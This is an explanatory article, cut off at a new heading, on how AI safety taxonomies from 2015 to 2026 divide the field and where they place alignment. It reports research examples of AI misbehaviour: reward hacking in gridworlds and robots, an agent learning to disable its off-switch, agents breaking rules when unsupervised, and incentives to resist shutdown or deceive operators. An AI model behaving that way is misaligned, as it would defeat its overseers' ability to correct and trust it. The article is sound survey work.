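# Where alignment sits in taxonomies of AI safety research

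## What does a taxonomy of AI safety research do, and what does it mean by alignment?

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some researchers prove theorems about software, others train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and others look for signs of trouble in systems already in use. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have published taxonomies that group related research into areas. These taxonomies differ in where they place alignment, which is the work of making an AI system's goals or behavior match what people intend or value. In some, alignment is one of several areas of safety. In others, it includes nearly all safety research, and some have no alignment category.

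Researchers disagree about whether robustness is part of alignment. A robust system keeps working as intended under unusual inputs, changed conditions or attack. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, made robustness one of four areas of safety research in machine learning (ML), and alignment another. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, listed robustness among the four objectives of alignment itself. The survey *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts the two classifications and notes that the exact meaning of alignment may differ across the literature. Hendrycks's and Ji's groups mean much the same thing by robustness, since both have rare events and deliberate attacks in mind, but they disagree about how much the word "alignment" covers.

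### The basic terms

Suppose a hospital installs an AI system that ranks emergency department patients by urgency. Safety research on this system would aim to prevent it from causing harm to anyone, such as leaving a patient with a heart attack in the waiting room.

Specification means stating what the system is supposed to do and asking whether that statement captures what people want. If the hospital tells the system to minimize the average wait, the system may put sprained ankles first, because treating quick cases first lowers the average. It would then meet its specification, but the specification would be wrong because the hospital intends to treat the sickest first. Alignment is the match between the system's goals or behavior and what the hospital intends. The two terms overlap because a bad specification is one cause of misalignment.

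The hospital needs robustness when a disease new to the system appears, or when patients learn which phrases move them up the queue. Monitoring means detecting hazards in and around the model, for example by sounding an alarm when today's rankings look unlike any earlier ones, or by searching for a hidden trigger that someone planted during training. Assurance means gaining justified confidence that the system behaves as intended, for example by running it on last year's patients and comparing its rankings with what the doctors eventually found.

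An accident is unintended harm from a poorly designed system, such as one that misjudges a sick child because its designers trained it only on adults. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a manager orders it to push uninsured patients to the back of the queue. Some schemes cover only accidents, so schemes differ in what they count as safety as well as in how they divide it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an influential list from 2016 as a set of accidental problems, mostly about alignment and robustness, and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues defined the scope of safety more broadly.

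### Narrow and broad alignment

Paul Christiano, who later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, defined alignment narrowly in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He called an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He compared such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help but may still get things wrong. The definition covers a system's motives but not its knowledge or ability. Christiano later called this "intent alignment."

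The hospital's system could meet this definition and still send a dying patient to the back of the queue. This could happen if it ranked patients by its best guess at who is sickest but misjudged a new disease. More medical data would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

In the broad sense, alignment means everything a system needs in order to behave acceptably. Ji and colleagues define it by conduct, as making AI systems "behave in line with human intentions and values." A system that misjudges the new disease fails to behave this way, whatever it was trying to do. The category therefore includes robustness research, along with any testing or regulation that would have caught the mistake. It is also broad enough to include specification, monitoring and assurance.

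The alignment area in Hendrycks and colleagues' taxonomy falls between broader and narrower definitions of alignment. Like Christiano, they treat robustness as a separate subject, but they include research on what people value, which he explicitly excludes. Christiano wanted a system that tries to do the right thing, and he considered working out what the right thing is to be a different problem.

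Misuse is hard to classify under either sense of alignment, because the answer depends on whose intentions count. The system that obeys the hospital's manager is doing what its operator wants. For this reason, Ji and colleagues accept that malicious use might not be a failure of alignment. They describe it as alignment with an ill-intentioned individual but not with universally held values. A broad definition of alignment still has to specify whom the system should agree with.

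Christiano preferred the narrow sense because he thought the wider definitions included many problems that were less urgent and would probably need different techniques. He still saw "non-alignment risks" from AI, as he called them in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. The one that scared him most was that humanity's thinking about what it wants could go wrong once machines do much of the thinking, with nobody outside the process to notice the error and start again.

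The narrow sense can be hard to apply in practice, though. Suppose the hospital's system learns its goal from records of what nurses do and concludes that they like to see quiet patients first. We could describe the system as trying to do what the nurses want but misunderstanding them, or as pursuing a goal that nobody holds. Its behavior is the same under both descriptions, but whether it is aligned by Christiano's definition depends on which one is right. The broad sense avoids this question but distinguishes less well between research projects, because if alignment covers everything that makes a system acceptable, readers learn little about a project from the label.

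The meaning of "alignment" has not settled. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* says people invented the term for the hard technical problem of building an AI system that people could safely delegate to. *Alignment and Safety, part one* describes a similar early use among people worried about human extinction, who used it to mean keeping a superintelligent system from going rogue. Safety can also be classed as part of alignment, rather than the reverse. The essay *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* treats making an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most cognitive work as well as people can) safe as only one part of the problem its author calls alignment. The author complains that people hear "AI safety" and suppose that a harmless, useless machine would count as a success.

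### What a taxonomy sorts by

Every taxonomy sorts by a question, called its basis of division. Five of these bases recur in AI safety, and they put the same event in different categories. The hospital system's failure with the unfamiliar disease is an example.

| Basis of division | Question | Where the hospital's failure goes |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of failure | What went wrong? | Patients unlike those in the training data |
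| Kind of defense | What would have prevented the harm? | Training on rarer cases, or an alarm that calls a doctor |
| Parts of a larger goal | Which ingredient of a good outcome was missing? | Competence, since the system's aim was right |
| Stage of development | When could someone have acted? | During training, in tests before release, or in operation |
| Type of risk | What sort of harm was it? | An accident, because nobody intended it |

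Hendrycks and colleagues sort mainly by kind of defense, while Christiano's later tree of problems sorts by parts of a larger goal. The choice of sorting principle affects alignment in particular. A scheme that sorts by cause has an obvious place for alignment, because a wrong goal is a cause of failure. A scheme that sorts by stage of development has no single place for it, because people work on a system's goals when they write the specification, train the system, and test it.

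Categories are mutually exclusive only if the author sorts problems by a single question and each problem has a single answer, but problems often have two. Ji and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to fetch a coin in the video game CoinRun. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent had learned the wrong goal, so this was a failure of alignment even in the narrow sense. It was also a failure of robustness, because the fault appeared only when conditions changed.

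Whether such overlap between categories matters depends on what the taxonomy is for. Hendrycks and colleagues place proxy gaming, where a system exploits flaws in the measure that stands in for what people want, under alignment, but they also call progress in robustness and monitoring key to dealing with it. This overlap isn't a problem for defending against proxy gaming, since a second safeguard is useful. It is more of a nuisance for anyone counting papers or money by category, because a single project may belong in two categories and they have to choose one.

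Gaps also arise in other ways. Authors tend to list the problems they know about rather than derive them from a definition, so a taxonomy may have no category for a problem nobody thought of. Sometimes they leave problems out on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues call their four problems a non-exhaustive list and set privacy and fairness aside for reasons of scope, while supporting research on both. The division into accident and misuse also has a gap. Ji and colleagues describe developers who neglect safety because they fear that being careful would make them lose the race. This fits neither category, because nobody means harm and no single poor design explains it.

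A taxonomy also differs from a ranked research agenda because it groups problems without setting the order in which to work on them. Published schemes mix the two. Hendrycks and colleagues chose four problems that they judged ready for research, which is a judgment about priorities, but they did not rank the four and argued that safety requires work on all of them. Christiano's view about urgency helped settle his definition of alignment. A reader can accept his categories but reject his priorities, for example by agreeing that working out what people want lies outside "alignment" while holding that it should come first.

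### The research priorities of 2015

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015, was the immediate precursor of the later schemes. Participants in a conference on the future of AI contributed to the draft, and the article was the basis for an open letter that gathered more than 8,000 signatures. Despite its title, the article does not rank its topics, and Russell and colleagues warn repeatedly that their examples are not exhaustive. It covers economics, law and ethics as well as computer science. Under computer science, they name four areas of "robustness research," each corresponding to a way a system may fail to perform as desired. They discuss all four areas for the short term, and again for AI that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

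Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties, or, in short, answering the question "Did I build the system right?" A model for this is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that runs a computer) that engineers have checked mathematically against a formal specification. AI systems are harder to verify because a robot's designer only partly knows the surroundings it will work in. Learning algorithms add to the difficulty.

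Validity concerns the question "Did I build the right system?" Russell and colleagues explain how this differs from verification using the form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ. A system with such a proof can still do harm if φ is false in the real world, so that the guarantee no longer holds, or if ψ is wrong. Their example of a wrong ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. No proof can catch this mistake, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against. In the terms of later taxonomies, validity includes both robustness problems (a false φ) and specification problems (a wrong ψ).

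Alignment appears here too, under long-term validity. Russell and colleagues doubt that anyone could write down human preferences for a powerful system that acts across many domains. They add that even encoding the law literally is beyond current methods, and would work badly because legislators assume that people will interpret the text sensibly. They suggest research on systems that acquire values, for instance by inferring a person's preferences from observed behavior. Alignment was thus a topic within validity, which was itself an area of robustness research, whereas Ji and colleagues later placed robustness within alignment.

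Security research studies how to prevent intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties, such as an intruder who breaks into the hospital's system and reorders the queue. It doesn't cover the manager who makes the same change, because the manager is authorized to use the system. Misuse by a legitimate operator therefore has no obvious place among the four areas. Russell and colleagues point out that security also overlaps with verification, since software without bugs gives an attacker less to exploit. For the long term, they also consider threats from the AI system itself, and propose research on "containers" for systems whose behavior might be undesirable.

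Control concerns how people can keep meaningful power over a system once it is running, which the article shortens to "I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The near-term example is the handover between an automated vehicle and its human driver. The long-term worry is that a capable system with a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then finish the task. Russell and colleagues call for work on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist shutdown or changes to their goals. Control fits oddly in a list that otherwise sorts failures by cause, such as a wrong proof, a wrong requirement or a break-in, because it is a kind of defense for use after something has already gone wrong.

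## How did the 2016 list of accident problems divide the field?

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Paul Christiano, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a much narrower list than the 2015 priorities. They dealt only with accidents in machine learning and chose five problems that researchers could begin experimenting on at once. Two years later, in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Sodhani (2018) still counted the paper among the most important on the subject.

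Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case where the designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system did something harmful that nobody expected. This definition excludes misuse.

### Three causes

The paper sorts accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. Most of its examples come from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system called an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The reward is a kind of objective function, a formula for scoring how well the system is doing.

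One cause of accidents is a wrong objective, which leads the system to do harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Another is an objective that is impractical to evaluate often. The designer can tell good results from bad, perhaps by asking a person, but can check only a few, and the system extrapolates badly from them. The third is poor learning despite a correct objective. The system would behave well if its beliefs were correct, but it has too little data, poor data, or a model too simple for the job.

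The first two causes overlap. A designer who can't apply the real measure often enough has to train on an easier substitute, which is itself a slightly wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge this overlap by counting the oversight problem, "to a lesser extent," among the problems of wrong objectives.

### The five problems

A fictional robot that cleans offices illustrates all five. Two of them, negative side effects and reward hacking, come from a wrong objective.

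Suppose a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because its reward depends only on the box. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but a room holds too many breakable things to list. Amodei and colleagues look instead for a general penalty on changing the environment. The simplest version penalizes the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's current state sᵢ and its initial state s₀. A robot that kept this distance small would resist every change, including the ones people make. A better version compares the future under the robot's actions with the future if the robot had done nothing, so it doesn't penalize changes that would have happened anyway. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box isn't being passive.

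"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalizing an agent's influence over its surroundings, as measured by empowerment. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between the agent's possible actions and its future state, or roughly how precisely its choices can determine what happens next. It doesn't measure how large the effects are. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as one bit, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone.

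Reward hacking occurs when an objective has an easy solution that scores well but defeats the purpose. If a cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans, it can make more messes. If a designer notices that offices are cleaner when more bleach is used and rewards the robot for using bleach, it can pour the bottle down the drain. Amodei and colleagues cite a real example from circuit design, in which an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby PC. They argue that such failures have common causes, such as goals that the agent can check only through imperfect sensors, and that research can address these causes.

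Scalable oversight is the problem of training an agent when its true objective takes too much time or effort to evaluate often. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw out candy wrappers but put aside a stray cellphone. It could ask people whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every item. Christiano and Brockman, who announced the paper for OpenAI, called the gap between easily evaluated approximations and what people care about an important source of accident risk. The main proposal is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, where the agent sees its reward in only a few training episodes but has to do well in all of them. Amodei and colleagues suggest starting with a simple task, such as balancing a pole, showing the reward in a random 10% of episodes, and checking whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it would with the full reward.

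The last two problems arise in learning. Safe exploration concerns the actions an agent takes to learn their effects. The robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers can guard against a few known dangers, for example by programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground. Amodei and colleagues doubt that this would work for an agent running a power grid, where nobody could list every possible failure. Having a person approve each risky action leads back to the oversight problem, because there may be too many actions to check.

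Distributional shift occurs when a model receives different inputs in use than in training, as with the hospital system and the unfamiliar disease. The cleaning robot might use harsh factory chemicals in an office, or wash a pet with soap because it never encountered one in training. Amodei and colleagues write p₀ for the training distribution and p* for the new one, and want a model that often does well on p* and can detect when it is doing badly. One standard method assumes that the inputs x have changed but their relation to the right answers y has not, so that p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x). The designer can then weight each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), so that examples more common in the new setting count for more. The designer cannot test the method's assumption without right answers from the new setting, and if it is false, the model may fail without warning.

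### Which of the five are alignment problems?

The paper has no category called alignment. If we use Christiano's narrow sense, in which an aligned system is trying to do what its operator wants, side effects and reward hacking are clearly alignment problems, because the robot pursues a goal that its owner does not hold. Scalable oversight is also an alignment problem, because it concerns how to train a system toward what people want when they can seldom give feedback. Safe exploration and distributional shift mostly fall outside alignment, because a system with the right goal can still make mistakes. For example, the robot that washes the pet is trying to clean the office but doesn't know what a pet is.

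Ji and colleagues' broader definition of alignment includes distributional shift, because they make robustness one of alignment's objectives. They define alignment by how a system behaves, so their definition would also cover unsafe exploration. Alignment therefore now refers to either three of the 2016 list's five problems or all five, depending on who is using the term.

The CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level instead of fetching the coin, is hard to classify by the causes in the 2016 list. Its failure falls under distributional shift, but more accurate beliefs about the coin's location would not have fixed it. The list has no separate category for agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct objective.

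Other researchers soon relabeled the problems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) draws on the accident list, among others, to frame a single "agent alignment problem", which is how to create agents that behave as their users intend.

### Why accidents, and why present-day systems?

Amodei and colleagues support work on six neighboring topics but leave them out of their list: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. They distinguish security from abuse by who controls the machine. A criminal who fools a face recognition system raises a security problem, while one who trains a hacking system commits abuse. Because the 2016 list excludes both, it leaves out most of the work on deliberate attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues later counted as robustness.

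The focus on present-day systems was partly a reaction to public discussion of AI accidents, which dwelt on superintelligent agents with badly chosen objectives. Amodei and colleagues thought such scenarios were unnecessary for discussing accidents productively and led to imprecise speculation. Olah (2016) made the same case in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* when the paper came out. Many researchers were also impatient with distant concerns. Conn (2016) recalled in *Transcript*, a recorded Future of Life Institute interview, that speakers at that summer's White House symposia on AI often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Researchers who felt this way could work on problems such as a robot that breaks vases without taking any view on superintelligence.

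*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was written with larger risks in mind. It described the same problems as likely to get worse as reinforcement learning improved, environments became more complex and systems acted with more autonomy, and it called for research that would help in both the short and the long term. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed the paper for those reasons. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, disclosed that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisors of the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder with an interest in risks from advanced AI. He recommended the paper to anyone wondering whether those risks were tractable.

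### The same summer's alignment agenda

In July 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had until then worked mainly on formal theories of reasoning, announced an agenda that put several of the same problems under alignment. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked which design principles would keep increasingly intelligent and autonomous systems "aligned with the interests of the operators." They described two approaches, value specification (stating the intended goal correctly) and error tolerance (building systems that avoid serious harm even when the stated goal is somewhat wrong).

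MIRI's agenda lists eight topics. The matches in the table follow a chart in *New paper* (2016), where MIRI announced the agenda and warned that some of the matches were very rough.

| Topic | What researchers would work out | Closest accident problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | How a system can notice that its training data do not settle a case, and ask | Distributional shift |
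| Robust human imitation | How to train a system to imitate people at difficult tasks | None |
| Informed oversight | How a system can help an overseer judge its work | Scalable oversight |
| Generalizable environmental goals | How a system can pursue a state of the world, not a sensor reading | Reward hacking |
| Conservative concepts | How a system's concepts can exclude odd edge cases | None |
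| Impact measures | How to penalize unwanted side effects | Negative side effects |
| Mild optimization | How a system can stop when a result is good enough | None |
| Averting instrumental incentives | How to remove a system's default reasons to deceive people or compete for resources | None |

Safe exploration has no counterpart among the eight. Distributional shift has a close one, and Taylor and colleagues say the underlying technical challenge is the same. They illustrate it with an old story about a neural network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but had only learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. They also argue that all reward hacking stems from a failure to specify goals about the environment. For example, a robot whose goal really was a clean office would gain nothing by closing its eyes.

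The two oversight problems differ more. Amodei and colleagues worry that human feedback is expensive, while Taylor and colleagues worry that it may be mistaken. Their example is a system that writes novels. It could plagiarize, and even a much cleverer reader might not notice, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect.

The topics without a match mostly come from expecting machines to be very capable. A system told to make 1,000 paperclips might use every resource it could get to make sure it had made them. Mild optimization would avoid this, for example by having the system choose at random from the best 1% of its possible actions instead of always taking the top one. Work on instrumental incentives continues the 2015 concern about systems that avoid being switched off, and also covers their reasons to gather resources. Amodei and colleagues mention shutdown only briefly, when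 discussing side effects.

In their workshop slides *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) say their goal is to learn how to train smarter-than-human systems to perform large, useful tasks. They therefore reject any solution that works only while the system fails to discover some fact, and they look for guarantees as strong as no significant mistakes after a certain period. Amodei and colleagues, by contrast, propose experiments with toy rooms and Atari games. Taylor and colleagues say their agenda differs mainly in taking on broader, less explored topics, and that they spend less time on areas where researchers can build on existing work.

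MIRI also used the word "alignment" more broadly. Yudkowsky's encyclopedia entry *AI alignment* (2015–2017) uses it as the overarching name for research on how to build advanced machine intelligences that produce good outcomes. In that usage, a system's failure to recognize an unfamiliar case is an alignment problem. In the accident scheme, the same failure counts as a problem with learning, a category in which the objective is correct by definition.

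The overlap between the lists is weak evidence that these problems are natural divisions of the field, because the lists are not independent. Christiano co-wrote the accident list, and Taylor and colleagues credit him with inspiring many of their ideas, especially informed oversight and human imitation.

### Real accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a short workshop paper, looks for real cases of three of the five accident problems in systems that companies have put into use. The three are safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight.

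For safe exploration, Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal car crashes. An Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and a Tesla Model S on Autopilot crashed into a truck near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, killing its driver. News reports focused on engineering failures: Uber's software did not identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and Tesla's did not distinguish a white truck from the sky. Raji and Dobbe argue that both companies were in effect testing on public roads, where failures were to be expected, so the safeguards were what mattered. In both cases, people failed to use a safeguard that existed. According to Raji and Dobbe, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's managers could review how test drivers behaved but rarely did, and it blamed an inadequate safety culture. The Tesla driver could have overridden the system, but he relied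 on it too much and did not act.

Raji and Dobbe's main example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that led to a class action over the exposure of subscribers' private records. They use it to argue that the people who control a system may knowingly accept harm to others for their own gain. They add harms that occur before a system does anything, such as the collection of millions of faces to train face recognition, low pay for data labelers, and the energy used for computing.

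For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe use the example of IBM Watson's Oncology Expert Advisor, on which a Texas cancer center spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from official guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to help. When a new drug changed lung cancer treatment based on a trial with only four lung cancer patients, Watson did not change its recommendations. Raji and Dobbe report that no physician trusted the tool enough to use it on patients before the program closed. The drug can't explain the closure, however, because they date the discovery to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the end of the program.

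Raji and Dobbe conclude that the list misses errors in ordinary engineering work, such as integration and maintenance. They want researchers to derive safety problems from real cases and the people affected by a system to have a say in its safety requirements, which developers now settle among themselves. Dobbe continued the argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which responds to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI risks.

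A defender of the narrow scope can answer much of this criticism from the 2016 paper. Amodei and colleagues never claimed to explain all harm from AI. They listed privacy and policy as separate subjects, and wrote that methods for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about each deployed system. The Netflix case is not an accident by their definition if the company knew what it was giving up. The Uber case is an odd example of exploration, since the car did not try an unfamiliar action to learn from it. The failure to identify the pedestrian looks more like distributional shift, which Raji and Dobbe did not examine. There is also no way to tell how often organizations rather than algorithms are to blame from a handful of cases picked because they seemed to fit the definitions.

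Leaving safety culture off the list is also defensible on practical grounds. Machine learning researchers can run experiments on reward functions, but they have few means of repairing a company's safety culture. A list written for them can leave that work to others without implying that it matters less.

The list's narrow technical scope is a better defense against the Netflix case than against the Tesla one. Amodei and colleagues treat human oversight mainly as a matter of cost and speed, and assume that people will give useful judgments when asked. The Tesla driver was already in the car, so his oversight added no cost, but he had stopped paying attention. Keeping an overseer alert is a design problem that engineers can test, so it fits even a narrow technical scope, yet none of the five problems covers it. The 2016 definition of accidents also includes "other machine learning-related implementation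 errors," which is close to what Raji and Dobbe found missing, but the list has no problem of that kind either.

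## What changed when safety was split into specification, robustness and assurance?

The 2016 list sorted accidents by cause, but the causes overlapped. In November 2017, Leike, Martic and six colleagues at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, proposed a sharper division in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They built nine small simulated environments to illustrate eight safety problems, and sorted the problems by comparing two scoring functions.

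### Two scoring functions

A gridworld is a board on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Leike and colleagues used boards of at most 10 by 10 cells and episodes, or attempts at the task, of up to 100 steps. The agent loses one point per step, and in several environments it gains 50 points for reaching a goal. Points like these make up the reward function R, which the agent observes and learns to maximize. Each environment also has a performance function R*, which the agent never observes and which measures what the designers want, including safe behavior.

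If R and R* differ, the designers have rewarded the wrong thing, which is a specification problem. If they are the same, the reward is right but something makes it hard for the agent to earn, which is a robustness problem.

A boat race illustrates specification. The designers want the agent to sail clockwise around a track, so the reward R gives it 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The agent loses 1 point per step. By stepping on and off a single arrow tile, it can gain a net 1 point every two steps, or about 50 points over an episode, the same as it would earn by sailing around the track. R* counts clockwise motion minus counterclockwise motion, so a boat that circles for 100 steps scores 100 and a boat that goes back and forth scores 0.

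The robustness example is a lake of lava with a bridge over it. R and R* are identical, and a ten-step crossing earns 40 points. The agent trains on one map and is tested on another, where the bridge is one cell higher or lower. After a million training steps, the two learning algorithms Leike and colleagues tried averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points on the test map. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode and lost 100 points.

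By this test, side effects and reward hacking from the 2016 list are specification problems, while distributional shift and safe exploration are robustness problems. Leike and colleagues left out the list's remaining problem, scalable oversight, along with interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its outputs) and formal verification, because they found such problems harder to build as gridworlds.

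The test is exact only because the researchers wrote R* themselves. They acknowledge that in real applications R* exists only implicitly, in the behavior the designer hopes for, and that neither the agent nor the designer can consult it.

### What two agents did in 2017

Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. A2C learns from the actions its current strategy produces, while Rainbow can also learn from stored experience of older strategies. Each algorithm trained for a million steps from 20 random starting points. The researchers discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so the results somewhat overstate how well the algorithms performed.

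| Safety problem | Kind | What the designers want | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | Specification | Do not disable the off-switch | A2C learned to disable it; Rainbow did not |
| Avoiding side effects | Specification | Move a box only where the agent can move it back | Both ignored whether they could move it back |
| Absent supervisor | Specification | Stay off a forbidden tile even when nobody is there to punish the agent | Both took the shortcut when the supervisor was away |
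| Reward gaming | Specification | Sail around a track; water tomatoes | Both went back and forth on one tile; both used a bucket over the head that made every tomato look watered |
| Self-modification | Robustness | Walk past whisky that makes most later moves random | Rainbow drank it; the task did not suit A2C |
| Distributional shift | Robustness | Cross the lava after the bridge moves | Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5 |
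| Adversaries | Robustness | Find a reward placed by a friend, by a foe or at random | A2C did almost optimally; Rainbow ended up doing poorly against the foe |
| Safe exploration | Robustness | Reach a goal on an island without touching water, even while learning | Both learned the route, but stepped into the water more than 100 times |

These results now matter mainly as history. Leike and colleagues expected the specification failures, since neither algorithm had any way to learn about R*. They also anticipated the complaint that it is unfair to judge an agent by a score it can't see. They answered that real reward functions will contain mistakes, and that people want a system to follow the spirit of its instructions. An agent could get the missing information in other ways, for example from human feedback or a built-in preference for reversible actions.

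The island environment shows a weakness in classifying problems by whether R, the reward the agent receives, matches R*, the hidden performance function. The two match here, so the problem counts as one of robustness. But the designers also want the agent to stay dry while it is learning, and that constraint is not part of the reward. A trained agent's score does not show how often it fell into the water during training, so Leike and colleagues had to count those steps separately.

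Leike and colleagues also suggested that safety researchers should give specification higher priority than robustness. An agent that becomes more robust collects more reward, so any agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function. This argument assumes that the agent is pursuing the reward it is given, and later experiments showed that a trained agent may not be.

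### What assurance added

Leike and colleagues ended by warning that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none, and they called for interpretability and formal verification to complement testing. Their two categories had no place for that work, because comparing R with R* doesn't show how to find out what a finished system will do.

In 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Their essay was the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog, which Vika (2018) announced that September in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. They expected their views to change, but thought the three areas were broad enough to organize current and future research.

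Assurance in this scheme means monitoring, understanding and controlling a system before and during its operation. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) summarizes the scheme and gives two examples: whether people can interpret how an agent chooses its actions, and whether they can easily and safely turn it off. For the hospital's ranking system, assurance would include a tool that shows why a patient moved down the queue and a way for doctors to take back control of the queue.

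Specification and robustness cover ways a system can go wrong, while assurance covers what people do to discover a failure and respond to it. The 2015 priorities similarly listed control, a defense, alongside causes of failure. Because assurance is a defense, it can help against both specification and robustness failures. DeepMind kept the idea of a second safeguard in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes monitoring and access control as measures that can limit harm even if the model is misaligned.

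### Three levels of specification

Ortega and Maini also distinguished three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designers want. The design specification is what they build into the system, such as a reward function. The revealed specification is the objective that best describes how the system behaves. In the hospital, the ideal is to treat the sickest first, and the design might be to minimize the average wait. If the system favors patients who use certain phrases, its revealed specification is to favor those patients.

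In the 2017 test, R* is the ideal and R is the design, so a specification problem is a gap between those two. "Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI" reports a wider definition from the 2018 essay, in which specification problems are divergences between the intended goal (the ideal level) and the behavior that appears in practice (the revealed level). Under the wider definition, a system could have a specification problem even if its designers had written the perfect reward, because the fault could enter during learning.

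Alignment falls mostly under specification on either definition, because "ideal specification" means what people intend. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" proposes a plan that depends on the assumption that a system can learn its user's intentions accurately enough, which the paper equates with learning to avoid various specification problems. Leike and colleagues had already argued that the specification problem would disappear if a system could learn a reward function that matched R*.

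Some alignment work belongs elsewhere in the scheme. Research on systems that accept being switched off is about what a system is motivated to do, but it counts as assurance because it is also about whether people can control the system.

### How the scheme spread

In 2019, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference, hosted a workshop named after the three categories. ICLR's workshop description, *Safe Machine Learning*, lists eleven research areas. Reward hacking, side effects and fairness come under specification. Adaptation to change, verification, worst-case robustness and safe exploration come under robustness. Interpretability, monitoring, privacy and interruptibility come under assurance.

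Two of these areas, fairness and privacy, were among the neighboring topics that the 2016 list left out. Interruptibility had moved from specification to assurance. Leike and colleagues counted the off-switch as a specification problem because the reward function did not account for whether the agent left the switch alone. The workshop's organizers put it under assurance, where the concern is whether the system behaves safely when people may shut it down. Both placements are reasonable, since the first is based on the cause of the failure and the second on the safeguard that the failure would disable.

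In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, used the three categories in an overview of AI safety. CSET describes robustness as staying within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and specification as ensuring that a system's behavior "aligns with the system designer's intentions," which is close to a definition of alignment. Its definition of assurance no longer includes control, and covers only seeking to establish that human operators can easily analyze and understand the system. CSET also sets aside how to train operators and how to fit AI into existing networks, though it says both deserve substantial attention. The case of the Tesla driver who relied too much on Autopilot would fall under the issues CSET sets aside.

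Engineers in other fields adopted CSET's version. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) uses CSET's three categories and treats assurance as analogous to interpretability, which narrows the term further. It also finds the three categories insufficient for human-machine teams in aerospace and adds other considerations.

The vocabulary is still in use, though the grouping varies. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of systems that plan and act with some independence, lists specification and robustness problems alongside scalable oversight and safe exploration in what it calls the classical framing of AI safety. That list has no heading for assurance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides its research on development into specifying the desired behavior, designing a system that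 meets the specification, and verifying that it does. Robustness appears under both design, as a property to aim for, and verification, as something to test.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

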